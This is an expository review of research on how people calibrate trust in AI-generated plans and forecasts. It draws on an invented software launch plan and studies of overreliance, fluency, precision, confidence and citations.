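# Calibrating trust in AI-generated plans and forecasts against realised outcomes

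## What it means to trust a plan or a forecast to the right degree

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a source of advice to how reliable that source is. Researchers first studied it among pilots, ship crews and factory operators who worked with automated equipment. The same problem now arises when someone asks an AI system for a long document about the future, such as a business strategy, a budget or a project timetable.

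In an invented example, the owner of a small firm is about to launch bookkeeping software for restaurants and asks an AI system for a twelve-month plan. The thirty-page plan forecasts revenue of $48,960 in month 12. It assumes that the firm gains 40 customers a month, that 3% of existing customers cancel each month, and that every customer pays $120 a month. The owner must decide now whether to hire two people based on this forecast. She needs a reason to believe it before she can see the result, and the reasons available to her differ considerably in how much confidence they justify.

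### Checking a figure and testing it

A plan is a set of proposed actions and the results its author expects from them. A forecast is a statement about the future that people can later find to be true or false, ideally with a probability, such as "a 70% chance of at least 400 paying customers at the end of month 12". A projection, such as the $48,960, is a forecast of a quantity, usually based on stated assumptions. The outcome is what happened, as measured by a method fixed beforehand. In this case, the method might be to add up the invoices customers paid in month 12, leaving out orders and promises.

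Verifying a figure means checking it against a source or redoing the arithmetic. The owner can do this in an afternoon. With 40 new customers a month and 3% cancelling monthly, she would have 408 customers at the end of the year, and 408 times $120 is $48,960. She finds that rival products cost about $120, and she traces the 3% to an industry survey. These figures all check out, but she still does not know whether 40 restaurants will sign up each month. If only 25 do, the same calculation gives $30,600.

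A figure or method is validated when someone has tested it against outcomes, for this plan or for enough comparable ones. The owner would be closer to having a validated projection if she had the AI system's revenue projections for fifty earlier launches of the same kind and what those firms then earned.

An auditor's clean report on a company's forecast is a strong form of verification, but it gives no assurance about actual results. *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023) reproduces model wording for such a report. The auditor says only that nothing has come to light to suggest the assumptions are unreasonable, but gives a positive opinion that the forecast was properly prepared from them. The auditor also warns that "actual results are likely to be different from the forecast", perhaps materially so.

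### Two ways to rely wrongly

Trust is a person's belief about how reliable a source is, while reliance is acting on the source's advice, whether or not the person trusts it. A business owner with a bank meeting tomorrow may hand over a plan she doubts. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". She may also trust the plan but not use it because her business partner objects.

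Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which leaves two ways of going wrong:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance gets more attention than underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice; 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Yet rejecting a sound plan can cost as much as following a bad one, and the loss is harder to see because accounts don't record revenue that never came in.

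Much of this vocabulary comes from engineering psychology. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See drew together research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They adopted two existing terms, misuse for relying on automation wrongly and disuse for rejecting what it can do. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. They treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the machine and leads to an intention to use it. The intention turns into reliance only if time, effort and circumstances allow. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and more specific when it attaches to particular functions rather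 than to the whole machine. Specificity matters for the software firm because its owner has good reason to trust the multiplication in her plan and much less reason to trust the figure of 40 customers a month. One general feeling about "the AI" will mislead her about one or the other.

Later research has often blurred the line that Lee and See drew between trust and reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, cites studies that claim to measure trust, some through questionnaires and others by observing behaviour. Some researchers openly use reliance as a proxy for trust, as Henrique and Santos (2025) do in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* because, they argue, no definitive measure of trust itself exists. A more serious problem is that researchers often measure reliance by agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. This measure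 also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, show that measures of trust can differ widely. They asked 298 people to judge from records whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases. Final answers matched the advice 73% of the time, but this agreement rate correlated only weakly with the trust participants reported in a questionnaire (r = .25, or about 6% of the variance). About half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds in only 35% of cases, so a good part of the agreement must have come from people reaching the same answer as the AI on their own. The exact percentages may not apply to other settings, because the stakes were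 imaginary and the AI was simulated, but counting agreement as trust has the same flaw elsewhere, since it includes answers people would have given without the advice.

Most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. An owner who didn't write down her own guess for month 12 before opening the plan will find it hard to say later what the plan changed.

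### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean a match between a person's trust and a system's capability, which doesn't require numbers. Forecasters use the word more narrowly, to mean that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a source is calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the events to which it gives an 80% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

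Suppose a lender has plans for 100 new shops and enough money to back 50. One source gives every shop a 60% chance of surviving, and 60 survive. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the lender choose which shops to back, and 50 picked at random would include about 30 survivors. Another source gives 50 of the shops a 90% chance and the other 50 a 30% chance, and 45 of the first group and 15 of the second survive. Its forecasts are just as well calibrated, and a lender who backs the first group ends up with 45 survivors.

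A well-calibrated forecaster may still have very little skill. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces this point to statisticians writing around 1980, among them Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. The usual example is weather forecasting. In the version in *Calibeating* (2022), rain falls every other day. One forecaster gives 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another gives 50% every day, and both count as calibrated. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong.

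It is worth having all the same. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it through a sum: forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_d$ are calibrated for a set of events if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it does not. Calibrated forecasts therefore tell you how many of the events will happen without telling you which. A lender rich enough to back all 100 shops could budget for 60 survivors on the word of the source that gave 60% to each. There is a practical gain too, which *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) illustrates with a traveller. Local people can learn from experience what a badly calibrated rain forecast means for carrying an umbrella, but a visitor has no such history and needs a forecast that she can take at face value. Most readers of an AI-written plan are in the visitor's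 position.

According to Höltgen, calibration helps with a decision only if it holds among events that matter equally. A plan might contain 100 forecasts, each at 80%, of which 80 come true. Ninety of them concern small deadlines, and 78 of those come true, but only 2 of the 10 about revenue do. The plan is perfectly calibrated overall, yet someone who staked money on its revenue forecasts would lose most of it.

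### The AI's calibration, the person's, and the decision

An AI system is well calibrated if the probabilities it produces match how often the predicted events happen. A person is well calibrated about the system if she expects it to be right about as often as it is. Either can be true without the other. A person who knows from long experience that the system's "90%" forecasts come true six times in ten can read 90% as 60% and do quite well with a badly calibrated source. A well-calibrated source does her little good if she never sees its probabilities, or if she takes every sentence in the plan as certain.

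Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, using questions with known answers. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned internally to its answer. They then showed people the question with the model's written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They call the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and people's confidence the calibration gap, and the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. People who saw the ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which have all since been superseded, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

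Accurate beliefs about an AI do not guarantee good decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. The paper compares this with the level of an ideally rational person who has the same information and wants the best expected payoff. The real person loses some payoff by following the AI too often or too seldom, and the rest by following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose that she and the AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on seven. If she follows it on four of those seven and on all three that it gets wrong, she follows it as often as it is right but answers only four questions correctly. Following it every time would have given her seven correct answers.

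This framework also differs from the two-by-two table in that Guo and colleagues grade the decision by what the person could have known when she made it, while advice is classified in the table by how it turned out. An owner who follows a well-supported plan and then loses half her customers to a flood appears in the table under overreliance, though she may have decided well. Before month 12, she can use only Guo and colleagues' standard, because the outcome isn't known yet.

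### Why plans are harder to judge than single answers

Nearly all of this research uses short questions whose answers the experimenter already has. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the records showed which students had graduated. A plan has no known answer when it is written, and its outcomes arrive late. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibrated trust as the reward a team lost by following the wrong opinions, and they point out that this can be computed only for decisions already made. The owner hires in month 1 and learns the revenue in month 12, by which time the vendor may well have replaced the model that wrote the plan.

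The claims in a plan also depend on one another. If cancellations run at 6% a month instead of 3%, revenue in month 12 falls to $41,880, and if new customers also come in at 25 a month, it falls to $26,160. The hiring schedule, the support budget and the date the firm repays its loan all rely on the same customer numbers, so one bad guess makes all of them wrong. The pages are consistent because they repeat that guess, but a reader can easily mistake the consistency for corroboration. The owner also tries only the plan she adopts, so she never sees how the rejected one would have turned out.

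Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust presupposes a known correct answer and a fixed set of options, so it can't handle decisions that lack them. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Neither the correct advice nor the bad result settles whether the hiker decided well, since waiting or turning back might have been wiser than taking either path. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of the framework of Guo and colleagues.

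The objection is a good argument against grading a whole plan as simply right or wrong. It is much weaker against the forecasts inside the plan, because anyone with the invoices can check whether there were "at least 400 paying customers at the end of month 12". The objection does show that accurate forecasts can help the owner only so far, since every number in her plan could prove correct and she might still have done better to sell the software to dentists.

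## How well people judge AI output before the outcome is known

Most experiments on how people judge AI output use short questions, but a few have asked people to judge plans before an AI system carried them out, research ideas before anyone had tried them, or a share price one month ahead. People in these experiments usually believed too much of what they read, but those who overruled the AI often did worse than if they had accepted its output.

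### Short answers

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people each rated 40 of a model's answers for how likely each was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants did not know the exam subjects well, so they had to rely on the explanation that came with each answer.

The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

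$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence in that band and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of its answers that were right. If people give 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and 12 are right, the error in that band is 30 percentage points, weighted by the band's share of all answers. For all three models, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, their error came mainly from overconfidence.

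To measure discrimination, the researchers paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

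The overconfidence comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected questions across the range of model confidence, so the set included many that the models found hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person used to a chatbot that is usually right would overrate it on such a set. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because someone can rate every answer too highly and still rate the right ones above the wrong ones.

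Another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in wording and length. Some began "I am sure", some "I am somewhat sure" and some "I am not sure". The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. People gave lower probabilities that the answer was right when the model expressed doubt, and higher ones when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, however. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

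People respond to expressions of doubt, so a model could help them by expressing doubt when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only those of their existing ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination were both closer to the models' own than in the full set. This is a simulation, so an experiment in which every participant sees matched wording might give a different result.

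However, matched wording didn't lead people to choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. The owner of the bookkeeping firm is in a stronger position because she can look for better evidence on a doubtful figure before she hires anyone.

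People who check factual claims have similar trouble knowing when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 whether they were right or wrong. They were less confident with explanations alone than with retrieved passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The time they took was only weakly correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.10).

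*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more work and finished it 25% faster than those without it. On a business case that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It does show that people can do worse by trusting a model too much or too little, since a consultant who refused to use GPT-4 would have lost the gains on the first set of tasks.

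### Plans that a reader could check

A plan has more to check than a single answer, and any step may be flawed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people notice such flaws. Its 248 participants worked with an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday errands and then carried it out in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws.

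The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group received the plan and its result, one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions while it worked, and one could do both. All participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and called trust calibrated when a person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. By that standard, people's trust was calibrated half the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

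The results for the 63 people who had no say in planning or execution show why. The share who trusted each plan follows from the calibration rates that He and colleagues report:

| Errand | Mark for the plan (1–5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
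| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

In the two groups that received their plans unedited (127 people in total), an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. The flaw in the currency plan was visible in its text. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent left out the second transaction every time.

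The last column also shows a weakness in how the researchers scored trust. They counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan led to the correct result in 78% of runs. Trust in the Japan plan counted as correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A person can therefore judge a plan correctly and still be wrong about its outcome. The bookkeeping plan could fail in the same way if its steps are sound but the firm carries them out badly.

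People who could edit the AI's plans had calibrated trust no more often than people who couldn't, although He and colleagues had expected editing to improve calibration. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Their edits raised the flawed currency plan's average mark slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4, but made all three sound plans worse. The alarm errand, for example, succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs when people left the plan alone and in 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Changing sound plans like this is a clear case of underreliance. Editing also left people more mentally taxed and less confident in the plans.

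People with more experience of language models trusted the agent more, but their trust in the plans was no better calibrated (r = 0.05). The bonus was only five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and people might read more carefully with their own money at risk. Participants also considered all three errands with flawed plans riskier than the other three, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task.

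People did better on a puzzle with a few simple rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people eight plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. A conventional search program wrote two of them, both correct. GPT-4o wrote the other six, and the researchers arranged for half of those to be wrong. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. When GPT-4o's plans came without any extras, participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly, or about three in four. A patient reader can find the mistake by following each ball from room to room, whereas readers could spot the flaw in the currency plan only if they remembered that the agent could take one action per step.

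For two of the GPT-4o plans, participants could ask for a revision by picking one of two lines, and the model rewrote the plan from there. Average trust afterwards was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without revisions, while correct judgements fell from 1.52 to 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant, and two plans per person is a very small test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan and so examined it less carefully. This possibility deserves a larger test, because people can easily ask a chatbot to improve its own plan, and the new version comes from the same model that made the original mistakes.

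Only explanations produced a significant improvement, raising correct judgements to 1.76 out of 2. But participants learned from the explanations whether a plan was right before they had to accept or reject it, whereas with the plain plans they learned this only after deciding. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's own explanation of its plan would help a reader find errors in the plan.

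### Research ideas before and after the work

A careful reader could find the flaws in the errands and puzzles by checking each step, but checking cannot establish whether a new research method will work. Reviewing a research proposal is therefore more like reading a business strategy. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert reviewers' opinions of research ideas on paper with reviewers' opinions after someone had carried the ideas out.

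The ideas, all for new ways of prompting language models, came from an earlier study by the same group. Human experts had written some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. Reviewers had already scored them without knowing which were which. For the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea at random within a topic they had chosen. Nineteen worked on ideas from experts and 24 on ideas from the model. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then each wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

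The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| Measure | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with each idea counted once, those final differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the model's scores fell further than the experts' is much stronger, with a statistically significant difference on every measure. The effectiveness score is the closest to a forecast, because reviewers first predicted how well a method would work and later saw the results. It fell by 1.88 points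 for the model's ideas and by 0.05 for the experts'.

A stricter second panel can't explain this, since the expert ideas kept their scores on three of the four measures. Si and colleagues also found that the researchers had made about three changes per project in both groups, all to details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset. Reviewers rated the two groups' projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for expert ideas and 6.42 for model ideas) and gave their code the same average score.

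One kind of change affected only the model's ideas. In six of them, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation, such as having native speakers rate the outputs, with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the planned human study had been a main reason for the high excitement score. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas. A difference in effort remains a possible explanation, because people working on the model's ideas spent 94 hours on average and those working on the experts' ideas spent 113, though Si and colleagues regard a difference of that size as normal in a small sample.

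They attribute most of the drop to reviewers being able to see more once the projects were finished. When reviewers had only the written idea, they often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis. One admitted that the result was "pretty hard to predict". When reviewers saw the finished projects, they noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and gains too small to matter. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the model's ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The first round of scores would therefore have been a poor guide to which ideas to fund.

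These reviewers were experts in the field, which makes the result more worrying for anyone judging a plan outside their own field. However, the result covers only one narrow kind of research, and the final scores are still opinions, although better informed than the first scores.

### A share price one month ahead

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of chip maker Nvidia's share price and asked each to forecast the price one month later. Some participants consulted ChatGPT alone, while the others discussed the share in small groups without ChatGPT. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

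In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the revised forecasts proved less accurate than the original ones for ChatGPT users and more accurate for those who had talked to peers. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, though the users may just have copied the format of the answers they read.

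The accuracy result is weak evidence because all three hundred forecasts were for the same share on the same day, which gives only one test of whether optimism was justified. The price that month evidently favoured lower forecasts, and if it had been high enough, the same $5.11 would have counted as an improvement. The shift in the forecasts doesn't depend on the outcome and is better supported. It also fits the findings of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), in which language models forecast share returns. The models' forecasts extrapolated recent trends too far, were too optimistic overall and gave ranges that were too narrow.

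No group reconsidered its forecasts without ChatGPT or discussion, so some of the change may have come simply from thinking again. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI advice with discussion among colleagues, but neither group tried that. They published the experiment in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, and no peer-reviewed paper with the full data appears to have followed.

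### How far the findings reach

Only the errand and robot-puzzle experiments tested people on plans, and those plans had few enough steps to check in one sitting. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and the one on factual claims concerned short answers. Research ideas resemble a business plan in that someone has to carry them out to learn whether they succeed, but the reviewers judged proposed methods and made no forecasts of dates, costs or revenue. The Nvidia experiment involved only one dated forecast. None of these teams asked people to judge a year-long business plan and then waited a year to see what happened. They also did not study what people learn from repeated feedback on their judgements, which other experiments have tested.

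All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of length on confidence depends more on the reader and may have changed less, but that needs testing with current models.

People who trust nearly every plan would also make fewer wrong judgements if the model were more accurate. In the errand experiment, people trusted 87% of unedited plans, whether sound or flawed. Half the plans were flawed, so people judged correctly 50% of the time. If only one plan in twenty were flawed, the same level of trust would make them right 83% of the time, but they would still catch only 13% of the flawed plans.

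## Why fluent, detailed and precise figures look as if they had been checked

The people who trusted 87% of the errand plans had little to judge them by except the text. Readers in that position tend to believe a claim more when it is easy to read, its numbers are exact, the writer sounds sure and the details make a good story. Psychologists found these habits in experiments on human advice, years before language models could write business plans.

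### Easy reading

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read, although colour was irrelevant to whether they were true. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". The usual explanation is that people notice this ease and mistake it for a sign of truth.

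The effect of colour was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 70 studies and put it at 0.49 standard deviations for statements people had already encountered. This matters because a long plan repeats its main figures many times. The owner of the bookkeeping firm might see the figure of 40 new customers a month in the summary, in the sales chapter and beside the hiring schedule, and by then accept it because it is familiar.

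People can unlearn the habit of associating ease with truth, at least in a laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood instead. The original association was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour.

None of these experiments used AI text, but a survey of ChatGPT users suggests that people notice errors mainly when the output looks bad. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of the users said they had encountered false statements presented as fact, and 58% of those people said that poor content had alerted them to the errors. The survey can't count false statements that went unnoticed because they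 read well.

### Exact numbers

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people prefer advisers who give exact numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants in the first part of the study read answers such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles" and judged the people who gave more significant digits to be more confident. In the second part, 163 people guessed the prices of items after hearing audience suggestions such as $60 or $63. For advice in later rounds, they preferred audience members who had given more precise estimates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this preference is based on apparent confidence, so a charlatan could use false precision to pass for an expert.

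Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the preference by the ordinary rules of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker gives an exact figure only if she has grounds for it and the listener has a use for it. A builder who says that a job will take 19 days has presumably worked it out, while one who says "about three weeks" may be guessing. Zhang and Schwarz report that exact figures no longer influence listeners more than round ones when listeners have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, honesty or willingness to cooperate. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* likewise states that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted.

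The bookkeeping plan's forecast of $48,960 gets its four significant digits from multiplication. The calculation starts from 40 new customers a month, a round number that could easily mean anything from 35 to 45. The same arithmetic gives $42,840 at 35 a month and $55,080 at 45. A range of $43,000 to $55,000 would give the owner a better idea of what information the model had, though even that range assumes that the price and the cancellation rate are right. Exact figures may also lead readers to use exact figures in their own forecasts, as perhaps happened in the Nvidia experiment.

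### Confident advisers

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the probability that each of several shares would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many forecasts the students believed each had got right. A forecast counted as right if the share moved in the direction the adviser thought more likely.

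Suppose one adviser gives each of ten shares a 70% chance of rising, another gives each a 95% chance, and seven rise. Both advisers were right about the direction of seven shares. An investor who listened to the first would have expected about three losses, while one who listened to the second would have expected at most one and might have borrowed money to buy more shares. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

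*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* later found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seemed very certain. Advisers who made several forecasts also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between forecasts, even if it was lower on average. That is a sensible way to judge a human adviser who knows some subjects better than others. But an AI-generated plan that gives its milestones chances of 85%, 60% and 72% will also seem more expert, even if the differences have no basis.

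### Detailed stories

A forecast that two things will both happen can't be more probable than a forecast that one of them will:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens, which is at most 1. Every case in which both happen is also a case in which $A$ happens, so the probability of both can't be higher than the probability of $A$. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule when the added event makes a better story. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

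In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, took part in an experiment on probability judgement. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters gave the more detailed scenario, in which the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, more than three times the probability.

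Each group saw only one statement. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that this rules out one objection to such experiments, that people who see both statements may read the short one as "a suspension without an invasion". A milder possible explanation is that the second group thought of a cause of a suspension that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A reader of a plan faces the same difficulty, because a vivid account of how 400 restaurants will sign up raises her estimate, and she gets no equally vivid account of what could prevent it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps but can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

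Detail can still be useful when it describes an action that improves the chance of success. Suppose the bookkeeping plan includes an offer to move each restaurant's old records for free. The offer may well make the firm more likely to reach 400 customers. But the chance that the offer works as described and the firm reaches 400 customers is still no higher than the chance that it reaches 400 by any route. The owner should therefore count the offer in the plan's favour, but remember that each added event is one more thing that has to happen for the plan to unfold as described.

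Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The share fell to 11% when the students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people helps readers see that one group is part of the other. Other psychologists think the new wording is just less ambiguous. Under either explanation, the owner will probably judge better if she asks how many of 100 similar firms would reach 400 customers, and how many would do so in the way the plan describes.

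### Citations, explanations and contradictions in AI answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance.

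Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 were shown random links taken from other participants' questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that even these raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, a citation adds 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but a random one adds 0.27 less, for a gain of about 0.13. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, so it probably overstates the certainty of all these results.

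Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Those who looked at a random citation trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citation, but they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less. Even the valid citations played no part in writing the answers, because the researchers ran a web search on each finished answer and attached the top results. A reader who sees a number in brackets naturally assumes that the writer consulted the source first.

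Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people followed the answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions after reading responses from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and they varied what came with each answer:

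| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers even without explanations or links, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

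The links probably helped because all of them were real and most led to accurate, relevant pages, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, which would account for part of that difference. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

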